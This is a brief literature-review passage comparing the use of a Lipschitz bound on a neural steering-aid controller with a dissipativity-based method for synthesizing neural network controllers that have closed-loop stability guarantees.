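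Juston, Gisi and colleagues (2025), in *APECS*, use a Lipschitz bound to keep a steering aid from responding too strongly to its operator, and note that the Lipschitz constant can also help analyse closed-loop stability. That analysis also needs a bound on the vehicle's behaviour. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* imposes a condition on the controller and the system together, which can account for the direction of the controller's response.
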